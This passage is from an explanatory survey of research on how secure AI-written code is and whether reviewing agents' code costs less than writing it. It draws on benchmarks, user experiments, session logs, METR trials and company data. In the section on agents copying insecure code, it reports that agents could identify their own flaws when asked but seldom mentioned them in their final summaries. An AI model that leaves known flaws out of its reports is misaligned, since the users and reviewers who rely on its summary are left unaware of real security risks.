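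Other people also found vulnerabilities that the scan had missed. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including the one Mythos had found. AISLE (2026), a company that sells a competing tool, had found six of the 18. The October release fixed another 24, and in November the team had 18 more waiting for the next release.

Planted flaws can help estimate how much a search that finds nothing should lower the estimated chance of a serious flaw. Together, the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge found 77% of the planted flaws. If a search had the same chance of finding a serious flaw, finding nothing would lower the chance that one exists from 50% to about 19%. For a program like curl, the remaining chance is probably higher than 19%, because many earlier searches have already missed any flaws that remain.

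## Whether developers notice insecure AI-written code

curl's security team expects vulnerability reports and checks them. Someone who asks a coding agent for a new feature usually gets code that appears to work, and may have no reason to suspect that it is insecure. Some users barely read the code at all, a practice called vibe coding. The risk depends on how often working AI-written code is insecure and how often its users notice.

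### How often working code is insecure

In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Roughly 40% of the code it wrote was exploitable, according to *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026). The tests covered situations with a high risk of vulnerabilities, so the 40% figure is not a rate for ordinary code.

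The security company Veracode gives a similar figure for later models. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites the company's finding that 55% of AI-written samples passed security tests and that newer and larger models did no better. Veracode sells security testing, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. In Surikov's own experiment, two static analysers flagged nothing in 54% of first drafts by Claude Opus 4.8, 47% by Sonnet 4.6 and 35% by the newer Sonnet 5. The 26 requests all invited particular weaknesses, some of the flags may be false alarms, and Surikov did not measure whether the code worked.

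A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) tested function and security together in *BaxBench*. They had models write web backends, the programs that answer requests on a website's server. The 392 tasks combined 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. They ran functional tests on each program, then attacks that security experts had prepared. One application was a calculator for formulas that visitors send in. An easy way to write it in Python is to pass the formula to `eval`, which will also run any other code a visitor sends.

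In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 wrote working programs 60% of the time, more often than any other model tested. No model wrote programs that both worked and were secure more than 35% of the time. Attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs, so at least that share was insecure.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly tested agents working in large existing projects. Its benchmark, SusVibes, consists of 186 features that developers of open-source Python projects first wrote with a vulnerability and later fixed. The researchers removed each feature and asked an agent to write it again. The request did not mention the vulnerability, although the agent's general instructions included a reminder about security. The researchers then ran the project's functional tests and the tests for the security fix. They had checked by hand that the security tests would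 not reject a different but equally secure solution.

One task was Django's function for checking passwords. The secure version does a dummy calculation when there is no usable password, so that the response takes about as long as usual. An agent's version returned immediately in that case. It passed the functional tests, but its running time leaked information about which usernames exist.

The security company Endor Labs has extended the benchmark to 200 tasks and tested newer agents.

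| Agent and model | Tested by | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | Zhao and colleagues | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Zhao and colleagues | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | Endor Labs | 62.6% | 17.3% | 72% |
| Cursor, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Endor Labs | 73.7% | 13.4% | 82% |

Endor Labs concludes that agents are getting better at writing working code but not at writing safe code. Its leaderboard is slightly more encouraging, since GPT-5.4 scores more than twice as high as Claude Sonnet 4's 7.8% for code that is both working and secure. The newer results in the table date from March 2026, so today's models may do better.

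Zhao and colleagues chose features that a person had got wrong, so the human failure rate on these tasks was 100%. These figures show that agents repeat many of the same mistakes, not that they write less secure code than people.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined applications that people had put online and found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of them. That figure may overstate the problem, because a single flaw anywhere in an application counts, but about two-thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities were critical or high in severity. The study traced the vulnerabilities to security requirements that the agent forgot, set aside to get a feature working, or never identified.

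### Agents copy insecure code around them

Newer agents can write secure code, but whether they do depends partly on the code already in the project. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred, removed the code there, and asked agents to write a replacement. Each task had two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The researchers compiled the result and ran it on an input known to trigger the old error.

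GPT-5.6 Sol's code compiled and withstood the input in 91% of attempts when the nearby code was secure, but in only 42% when it was insecure. The average drop across five agents, including ones using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35 percentage points.

When the researchers asked three of the agents whether the code they had just written contained any bugs, the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. But they rarely mentioned flaws unless asked. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned a possible flaw in its final message for 12% of its vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A user who reads only the agent's summary will therefore seldom learn about the problem.

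### An experiment with and without an assistant

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on whether users notice insecure AI-written code. The researchers randomly gave some participants an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model largely unrelated to today's Codex agent. After exclusions, 33 people had the assistant and 14 did not. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours for six short programming tasks. The researchers dropped one task because it was worded too vaguely.

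The /safedir function was one of the remaining five. Perry and colleagues counted an answer as fully secure only if neither ".." nor a symbolic link could lead out of the directory.

| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open only files in /safedir (Python) | 12% | 29% |
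| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. For the /safedir task, the assistant often supplied a function that only checked whether the path began with /safedir. One participant first got a function that opened any file, asked for one that refused files outside /safedir, and accepted this faulty check. Those who wrote a secure version either already knew that they had to resolve the path or learned it by searching the web. People with an assistant may have searched less.

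On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it. The most direct evidence on whether people notice insecure code is from those who gave insecure answers. On the encryption task, they rated their code 3.5 for security on average with the assistant and 2.0 without it. People who trusted the assistant less tended to do better. On the /safedir task, the average trust rating was 1.5 among people with secure answers and 4.0 among those with insecure ones. One participant trusted the assistant because "it used library functions".

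The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Some differences on individual tasks were significant in simple tests, but none remained significant after Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' experience and the number of tasks tested. The result for all five tasks combined narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The group without the assistant had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points in that group's results.

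About 85% of the participants were students, and the model was so limited that it often answered the C task in another language. A current model would make fewer of these mistakes. It might also make people more confident in code that still has mistakes, but this experiment cannot show this.

### Why a study of C found little effect

In an earlier experiment, Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues had people write C functions with a weaker version of Codex. Perry and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive about whether the assistant led to more vulnerabilities.

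The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because Perry and colleagues found no large difference in security on their own C task either. Their participants never copied the assistant's output directly on that task, partly because it kept producing JavaScript or Go. Such obvious errors gave them little reason to trust it. Secure C is also hard to write without help. Only two of the 14 people without the assistant managed it, which left little room for the assistant to make things worse. Some people with the assistant also solved an easier version of the problem, for instance by leaving out the commas, and so had fewer chances to make a mistake.

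In Python and JavaScript, the assistant more often produced code that ran and looked finished. The harm may therefore be greatest when a model's code satisfies the user but is not reliably secure. This explanation fits both studies, but neither tested it, and chance could account for part of the difference.

### Coding agents in real projects

Today's agents write whole features instead of short functions, and their users can correct them over many rounds. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public projects. The developers had installed a tool that logs their sessions and records which lines the agent wrote. The researchers ran the static analyser Semgrep on each project before and after every commit (a saved set of changes) and counted the new security warnings.

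Commits in which an agent wrote at least 99% of the added code introduced 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, about 3.8 times the rate for human-only commits (0.12). Commits with a more even mix of human and agent code introduced 0.15, only slightly more than human-only commits. Agents' code may be safer when people help write it, but the work people hand over completely may also differ from the work they share with agents.

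Several things could distort the comparison:

- Like other static analysers, Semgrep raises false alarms and misses some flaws.
- A single rule produced 33% of the warnings. It flags automated build steps that refer to someone else's component by a label, which the component's owner can later move to different code. This is a real risk, but quite unlike a hole in the program itself. If these warnings are concentrated in agent-written commits, they could explain much of the gap.
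- The developers chose to share their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project of the company that makes the logging tool.
- The rate for all commits together was 0.13, so commits written almost wholly by agents can have supplied at most about 6% of the added lines. If the other commits included large imported libraries or data files, those would lower the human rate without showing that people write safer code.

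The result is concerning, but the factor of 3.8 is not a reliable estimate of how much less secure agents' code is.

Only 59% of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit, and users deleted most of the rest. Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of its turns. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, a larger share of it survived (65%), which Baumann and colleagues point out may reflect better code or less scrutiny. These figures do not show how often users rejected code because it was insecure.

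### What developers look for and what they approve

Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers about security between November 2025 and January 2026, then watched 14 of them do ordinary programming tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to see what they checked. The tasks had security problems that the instructions did not mention. For example, one existing function saved every upload under the same temporary name, so two people uploading at once could receive each other's files.

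Only two of the 14 participants noticed a problem that no one had mentioned. One saw that the AI's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and the AI identified attacks that overload the server as a risk. Either none or two of the 14 had mentioned security in their first request (the paper gives both figures), even though they had just been discussing it.

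With 14 people, the true share who would notice could plausibly be from 2% to 43%. The participants also had little at stake. One said he was satisfied with the result but would not have been satisfied with it in his actual job.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that many know they are not checking everything. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Half also agreed that they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

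Agents can create security problems without writing any bad code. They ask permission to run commands, read files or use the internet, and a command that exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished program. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Among other developers, 67% did, which was not significantly different.

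Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of security or privacy incidents or bad practices involving agents, 70% often approved actions without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The answers are self-reported, and the sample was not representative. Approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought can also be sensible.

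### Why people may miss flaws in code they did not write

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion or overlook a problem the machine did not flag. Overlooking such problems is especially dangerous for security because the flaw is often a missing check, as in Heartbleed.

Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that AI also removes a safeguard. Programmers who change an unfamiliar system by hand have to understand it first, or the change probably won't work. But if an agent's change passes its tests, a reviewer can approve it without understanding it, and nothing will reveal this. Reviewers therefore have to judge how well they understand the code, and people are bad at that. Spinellis cites research in which people overestimated how well they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers.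 Language models make this worse by writing code that looks plausible even when it is wrong.

The safeguard was never complete. Perry and colleagues cite a study that found code copied directly from the website Stack Overflow in 15.4% of Android apps, 97.9% of which had vulnerabilities. Developers can also understand how code works without thinking about how someone might attack it. The developers who originally wrote the SusVibes features got them to work, but every one was insecure.

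Parts of the argument have some support. Perry and colleagues found the overconfidence that automation bias would predict, and the assistant probably caused it, because they assigned the assistant at random. But the assistant may also have affected people in other ways, for example by replacing web searches that would have warned them. The survey supports Spinellis's claim that people approve code they don't understand, but it relies on self-reports.

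Spinellis also expects junior programmers to be at greater risk. Bappy and colleagues found no link between experience and noticing a problem, but only two participants noticed one, too few to reveal a pattern. Knowledge of security may matter more than years of programming. On Perry and colleagues' database task, participants with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's answers, while the others copied 25%.

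None of these studies tested the central claims in isolation. Researchers could test for automation bias by giving reviewers identical flawed code and telling half of them that a colleague wrote it and half that an AI did. They could test whether writing code forces understanding by having some people write a feature and others review a finished version, then asking both groups how an attacker might misuse it.

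### What has helped

Reminding people about security seems to help them spot and avoid insecure code. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers received ChatGPT answers that the researchers had altered to include insecure code. Developers often trusted suggestions such as MD5, an obsolete hashing method, but security prompts and guidelines reduced their use of insecure code. Braz and colleagues similarly found that people reviewing ordinary code spotted vulnerabilities far more often when asked to look for them.

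Reminding the agent about security also helps, but by varying amounts. Sun and colleagues added a sentence to the request asking for good security practice and no common vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 91% to 100% with secure code nearby, and from 42% to 68% with insecure code nearby. On SusVibes, telling an agent with Claude Sonnet 4 which type of vulnerability to avoid raised the number of solutions that were both working and secure only from 22 to 28 out of 186. When the agent had to identify the likely risks itself, it produced 27 such solutions, but the number of working solutions, secure or not, fell from 106 to 93.

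A developer can also ask the agent to look for bugs once the code is finished, as one of Bappy and colleagues' participants did. In Sun and colleagues' study, agents recognised their own flaws 70% of the time, which suggests that asking is worth the small effort. However, Sun and colleagues asked only about code they knew was vulnerable, so the result does not show how often an agent would report flaws in secure code.

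Surikov automated the whole process, using one model to write the code, another to review it, and the first again to try to fix the reported problems. This reduced static analysers' warnings by 42% on average across four Claude models. When the first model was also given the analysers' warnings, the reduction was 57%, but Surikov measured this with the same analysers, so some fixes may have removed the warning without removing the flaw. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced a new kind of warning, and Surikov did not check whether the repaired programs still worked.

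## Whether reviewing AI-written code costs less than writing it

A developer who gives a task to a coding agent reviews the code instead of writing it. Whether this saves work depends on how long the review takes, how often the developer rejects the code, and how much harm missed defects do.

### The cost of one task

Suppose that a developer who rejects an agent's code then writes the code without help. Six quantities determine the cost:

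- w is the time it takes to write the code.
- r is the time it takes to review the agent's version.
- q is the probability that the developer rejects the agent's version.
- e₀ is the probability that the developer's own code has a defect that nobody notices before release.
- e₁ is the same probability for AI-written code that the developer has accepted.
- L is the average loss from such a defect, converted into minutes of work.

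Writing the code costs w + e₀L on average. Delegating always costs r for the review. With probability q the developer then also pays the full cost of writing, and with probability 1 − q they accept the code and risk a hidden defect. Delegating is cheaper when

r + q(w + e₀L) + (1 − q)e₁L < w + e₀L.

For example, if r = 20 minutes, q = 0.3, w = 60 minutes, e₁ = 0.1 and e₀ = 0.05, writing takes 60 + 0.05L minutes and delegating takes 38 + 0.085L minutes.

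| Loss per defect (minutes) | Cost of writing (minutes) | Cost of delegating (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70 | 55 |
| 630 | 92 | 92 |
| 2,000 | 160 | 208 |

The developer should delegate if a defect would do less harm than losing about 630 minutes, or ten and a half hours. A mistake in an internal chart might do less harm than that, while a leak of customer data would do far more.

The condition can also be written as

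r < (1 − q)(w − (e₁ − e₀)L).

If accepted AI code is no more defective than the developer's own, so that e₁ = e₀, the loss does not affect the choice. Delegating is then better whenever the review takes less than (1 − q)w, which is 42 minutes here. If accepted AI code is more defective, a large enough loss makes delegating worse no matter how quick the review is. In the example, this happens once the loss reaches 1,200 minutes.

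A developer who only checks that the code runs may have a high e₁. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots on statistical programming. The agents removed almost all the failures in which a script did not run or left out results, but only about half of those in which it ran and returned a wrong value. A quick look would therefore miss most of the remaining failures.

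Developers often send rejected code back to the agent instead of writing it themselves. If every new version takes as long to review and is as likely to fail as the first, the break-even loss is still 630 minutes. On a hard task the agent may keep failing, so the developer needs to know when to give up.

### What the formula leaves out

The result is sensitive to small changes, including costs that the formula ignores.

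| Change to the example | Break-even loss per defect (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 630 |
| The review takes 40 minutes instead of 20 | 57 |
| The developer rejects 60% of the agent's code instead of 30% | 200 |
| 6% of accepted AI code has a hidden defect, instead of 10% | 3,100 |
| The developer also spends 10 minutes on prompts | 340 |
| Human-written code needs a colleague's 15-minute review, and AI-written code doesn't | 930 |

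If a colleague takes equally long to review the final code whether a person or an AI wrote it, the review time doesn't affect the comparison. But if AI-written code takes the colleague longer, the extra time counts against delegating to the AI.

Writing code also teaches a developer how the system works, which makes later changes and reviews faster. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average.

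The formula also omits maintenance. Every later change takes longer if AI-written code is harder to maintain than the developer's own, but delegating saves more time than the formula predicts if the AI's code is tidier.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR has tried to measure directly how much time AI saves. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. The 246 tasks they completed took two hours each on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

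Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Surveys in which developers estimate their own time savings, including vendor-sponsored ones, are therefore better evidence of what developers think of AI tools than of how much time the tools save.

The developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Tasks took longer with AI, so that 9% equals about 11% of the time the same work would have taken without it. Review took substantial time, but developers also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers. The 44% is a share of individual suggestions, so it doesn't give q, the probability of rejecting the code for a whole task. For comparison, 59% of the code that agents produced in Baumann and colleagues' recorded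 sessions ended up in a commit.

The trial counted the time developers spent making changes reviewers asked for, and the projects had high standards for merging code. Developers therefore could not save time by submitting poor work, which makes the trial a fairer comparison than a count of lines or commits. However, the trial did not count the time reviewers spent.

The developers also knew their projects extremely well, so they could write code quickly and had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines, which made it hard for the models of the time to find the relevant code.

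In a second trial that METR started in August 2025, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In the results METR (2026) published in February, a negative number means tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
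| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so by themselves they don't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks the results probably understate the gain, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

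The results are also harder to interpret because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it difficult to report how long each task took. Some also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI. METR considers the data very weak evidence of how large the gain is, but thinks AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before. The 19% slowdown is a poor guide to AI's effect today because agents have improved since it was measured.

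### AI-written C++ at a large company

Company records cover far more code than these trials and include what happens in review. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) at Google studied 3.52 million code changes made at a large technology company from April 2025 to April 2026. The company's tools record which parts of a change a developer typed and which an AI generated. AI's share of the code with a known origin rose from 29% to 69% over the year.

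The study compared AI-written and human-written changes in C++.

| Measure | AI-written changes relative to human-written ones |
|---|---|
| Review threads that the author must resolve before submitting | 1.92 |
| All review comments | 1.39 |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 |
| Time to merge | 1.19 |
| Failed builds | About 1.3 |
| Changes that developers later reverted | About 0.9 |

AI-written changes clearly needed more attention from reviewers, but they were also larger, with a median of 89 lines affected compared with 33 for human-written changes. These review figures are not adjusted for size, so reviewers may have made fewer comments per line of AI-written code. If an agent did in one change what a person would have split into three, its code might even have needed less review per task. The study doesn't show how long either kind of change took to write, so it can't show whether delegating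 saved time.

The lower revert rate suggests that, after a thorough review, accepted AI code was no more likely than human code to quickly cause serious problems. But the revert rate doesn't count defects that nobody notices for months. AI-written changes also contained a larger share of new code, which may have had fewer users at first and so fewer chances to fail.

Some problems appeared only after release. Over the year, processor use grew about 5% more and memory use about 8% more in mostly AI-written functions than in mostly human-written ones. The AI-written code made more unnecessary copies of data and used the company's optimised libraries less. These inefficiencies may be partly avoidable. When the researchers had a model rewrite 50 functions and told it which inefficiencies to avoid, static analysers gave 11.1% fewer efficiency warnings than without this advice.

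### More code without much more finished work

In the Harvard working paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) examine whether agents help firms finish more work. They use data on 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. They compare firms that adopted agents early with firms that adopted them later or not at all, assuming that these firms would otherwise have developed similarly.

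After a firm adopted agents, its developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks and larger projects they completed did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that the tasks had become longer, a change that could have hidden an increase in output.

Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that attributes the gap between code and software output to code review. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes nearly doubled, and the number of comments per pull request rose by 35%.

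Larger pull requests probably don't explain much of this. If lines rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, the average pull request grew by only about 6%. The code may have needed more correction, or reviewers may have become stricter because they knew an AI had written it.

The figures also don't measure how much longer people spent reviewing. The 49% includes time when nobody was reading the pull request. Some of the extra comments probably came from AI reviewers, which wrote 23.3% of all review comments. If the 35% increase includes those comments, and AI reviewers wrote hardly any before, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4%. The near doubling of change requests is harder to explain this way, and is better evidence that agents' work needed more revision.

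Two companies that sell software for measuring engineering teams give conflicting accounts of review times. Jellyfish, writing about an earlier version of the Harvard paper, said that pull requests were moving faster in its data. Faros AI reported that review took 91% longer in teams that used AI heavily, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). Both companies benefit when managers want to measure the effects of AI, and neither claim shows that AI caused the change.

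LeadDev describes a University of Chicago study with results more favourable to agents. Companies that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39% more pull requests than similar companies, with no significant rise in reverts soon afterwards. The comparison covered only 24 companies with the agent and eight without it. Its result is compatible with that of Chen and Stratton, who also found more pull requests, but little or no increase in completed tasks.

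Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, likewise found that large gains on individual tasks only partly carried over into software that people release and use. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not. They estimate that AI is a poor substitute for human effort in producing software, so the work that still needs people limits the benefit of generating more code with AI.

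### Cheaper for the author or for the team

An agent can save its user time while taking more of their teammates' time. Suppose a developer takes 60 minutes to write a change and a senior colleague takes 15 minutes to review it. With an agent, the developer spends 15 minutes writing the prompt and glancing at the result, but the colleague needs 40 minutes to review it. The total falls from 75 minutes to 55, so delegating looks worthwhile.

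Now suppose the team has two developers, each with six hours a day to write code, and only the senior colleague may approve changes. The colleague has three hours a day for this. Without the agent, the team finishes 12 changes a day. With it, the developers could submit 48, but the colleague could review only four or five. If the developers also reviewed each other's changes, the team could finish about 16.

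Firms seem to be having more of their workers review code. In the Harvard study, the share who do so rose by 14% after firms adopted agents. But not everyone can review every change well. Bacchelli and Bird found that people who don't know the files tend to give shallower feedback.

Delays can grow even if each review takes no longer than before. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes how faster code generation can make review queues longer. In the simplest queue model, with random arrivals and review times, a pull request takes an average of 1/(c − a) days to get through, where c is the number the team can review in a day and a is the number that arrive. If c is 10 and a is 7, the average is a third of a day. If a rises by 23%, as in the Harvard study, the average more than doubles to about 0.7 days.

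The extra work can also fall on people who never chose to use an agent. Scientific American reports that engineers sometimes have to help colleagues whose AI-written software is incomplete, and that low-quality AI-written submissions take up the time of some open-source developers. Someone who submits such code may save less time than others spend dealing with it. METR's trials measured only the time of the person doing the task, so their results would not include this extra work.

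### Cheaper because review is easy or because people skip it

Delegating also saves time if nobody reviews the code properly. Suppose every version the developer rejected in the earlier example had a defect. Then 37% of the agent's versions were defective, since the developer rejected 30% and accepted another 7% with hidden defects. Accepting everything without review would take no time at first but lead to later losses of 0.37L.

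| Loss per defect (minutes) | Write the code | Delegate and review | Delegate without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63 | 42 | 19 |
| 200 | 70 | 55 | 74 |
| 2,000 | 160 | 208 | 740 |

Skipping the review takes the least total time, counting losses from defects, if a defect loses less than about 130 minutes, as it might in a script that someone runs once. But a record of working hours leaves out those losses. It would contain 60, 38 and 0 minutes for the three choices, so skipping the review would look best even for a payment system.

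Evidence on how often people skip reviews is mixed. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests merged in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those that did show signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The rate was below 30% for accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of pull requests, though some of these accounts may not have used AI to write the code.

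Reviewers also left fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. The median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more code. Comment counts alone can't show whether reviewers were reading less carefully or the code needed fewer comments.

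Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests on GitHub received no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests.

Agents' pull requests get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the code, compared with 21.5% for human-written pull requests.

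Agents may not be the reason for lighter reviews. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after their projects began using agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in projects without agents. The developers who worked with agents also did slightly more testing.

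A review can be quick without being careless if tools reduce what the reviewer has to check. Android's Rust changes, for example, got through review faster than its C++ changes, and the Rust compiler had already ruled out most memory errors. An AI reviewer that costs between a few cents and a few dollars can also save people some reading, but it can't rule out errors as the compiler does.

A team whose reviews have become faster can check whether it is saving time overall by tracing the bugs that reach users back to the changes that introduced them. If the share of accepted changes with serious bugs stays the same or falls, the saving is probably real. If the share rises, the time saved on review is going into repairs. This check takes months because some bugs stay hidden for a long time. Even then, as Spinellis points out, nothing reveals whether a reviewer understood the code. Code can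 work well for a year before someone has to change it and finds that nobody knows how it works.
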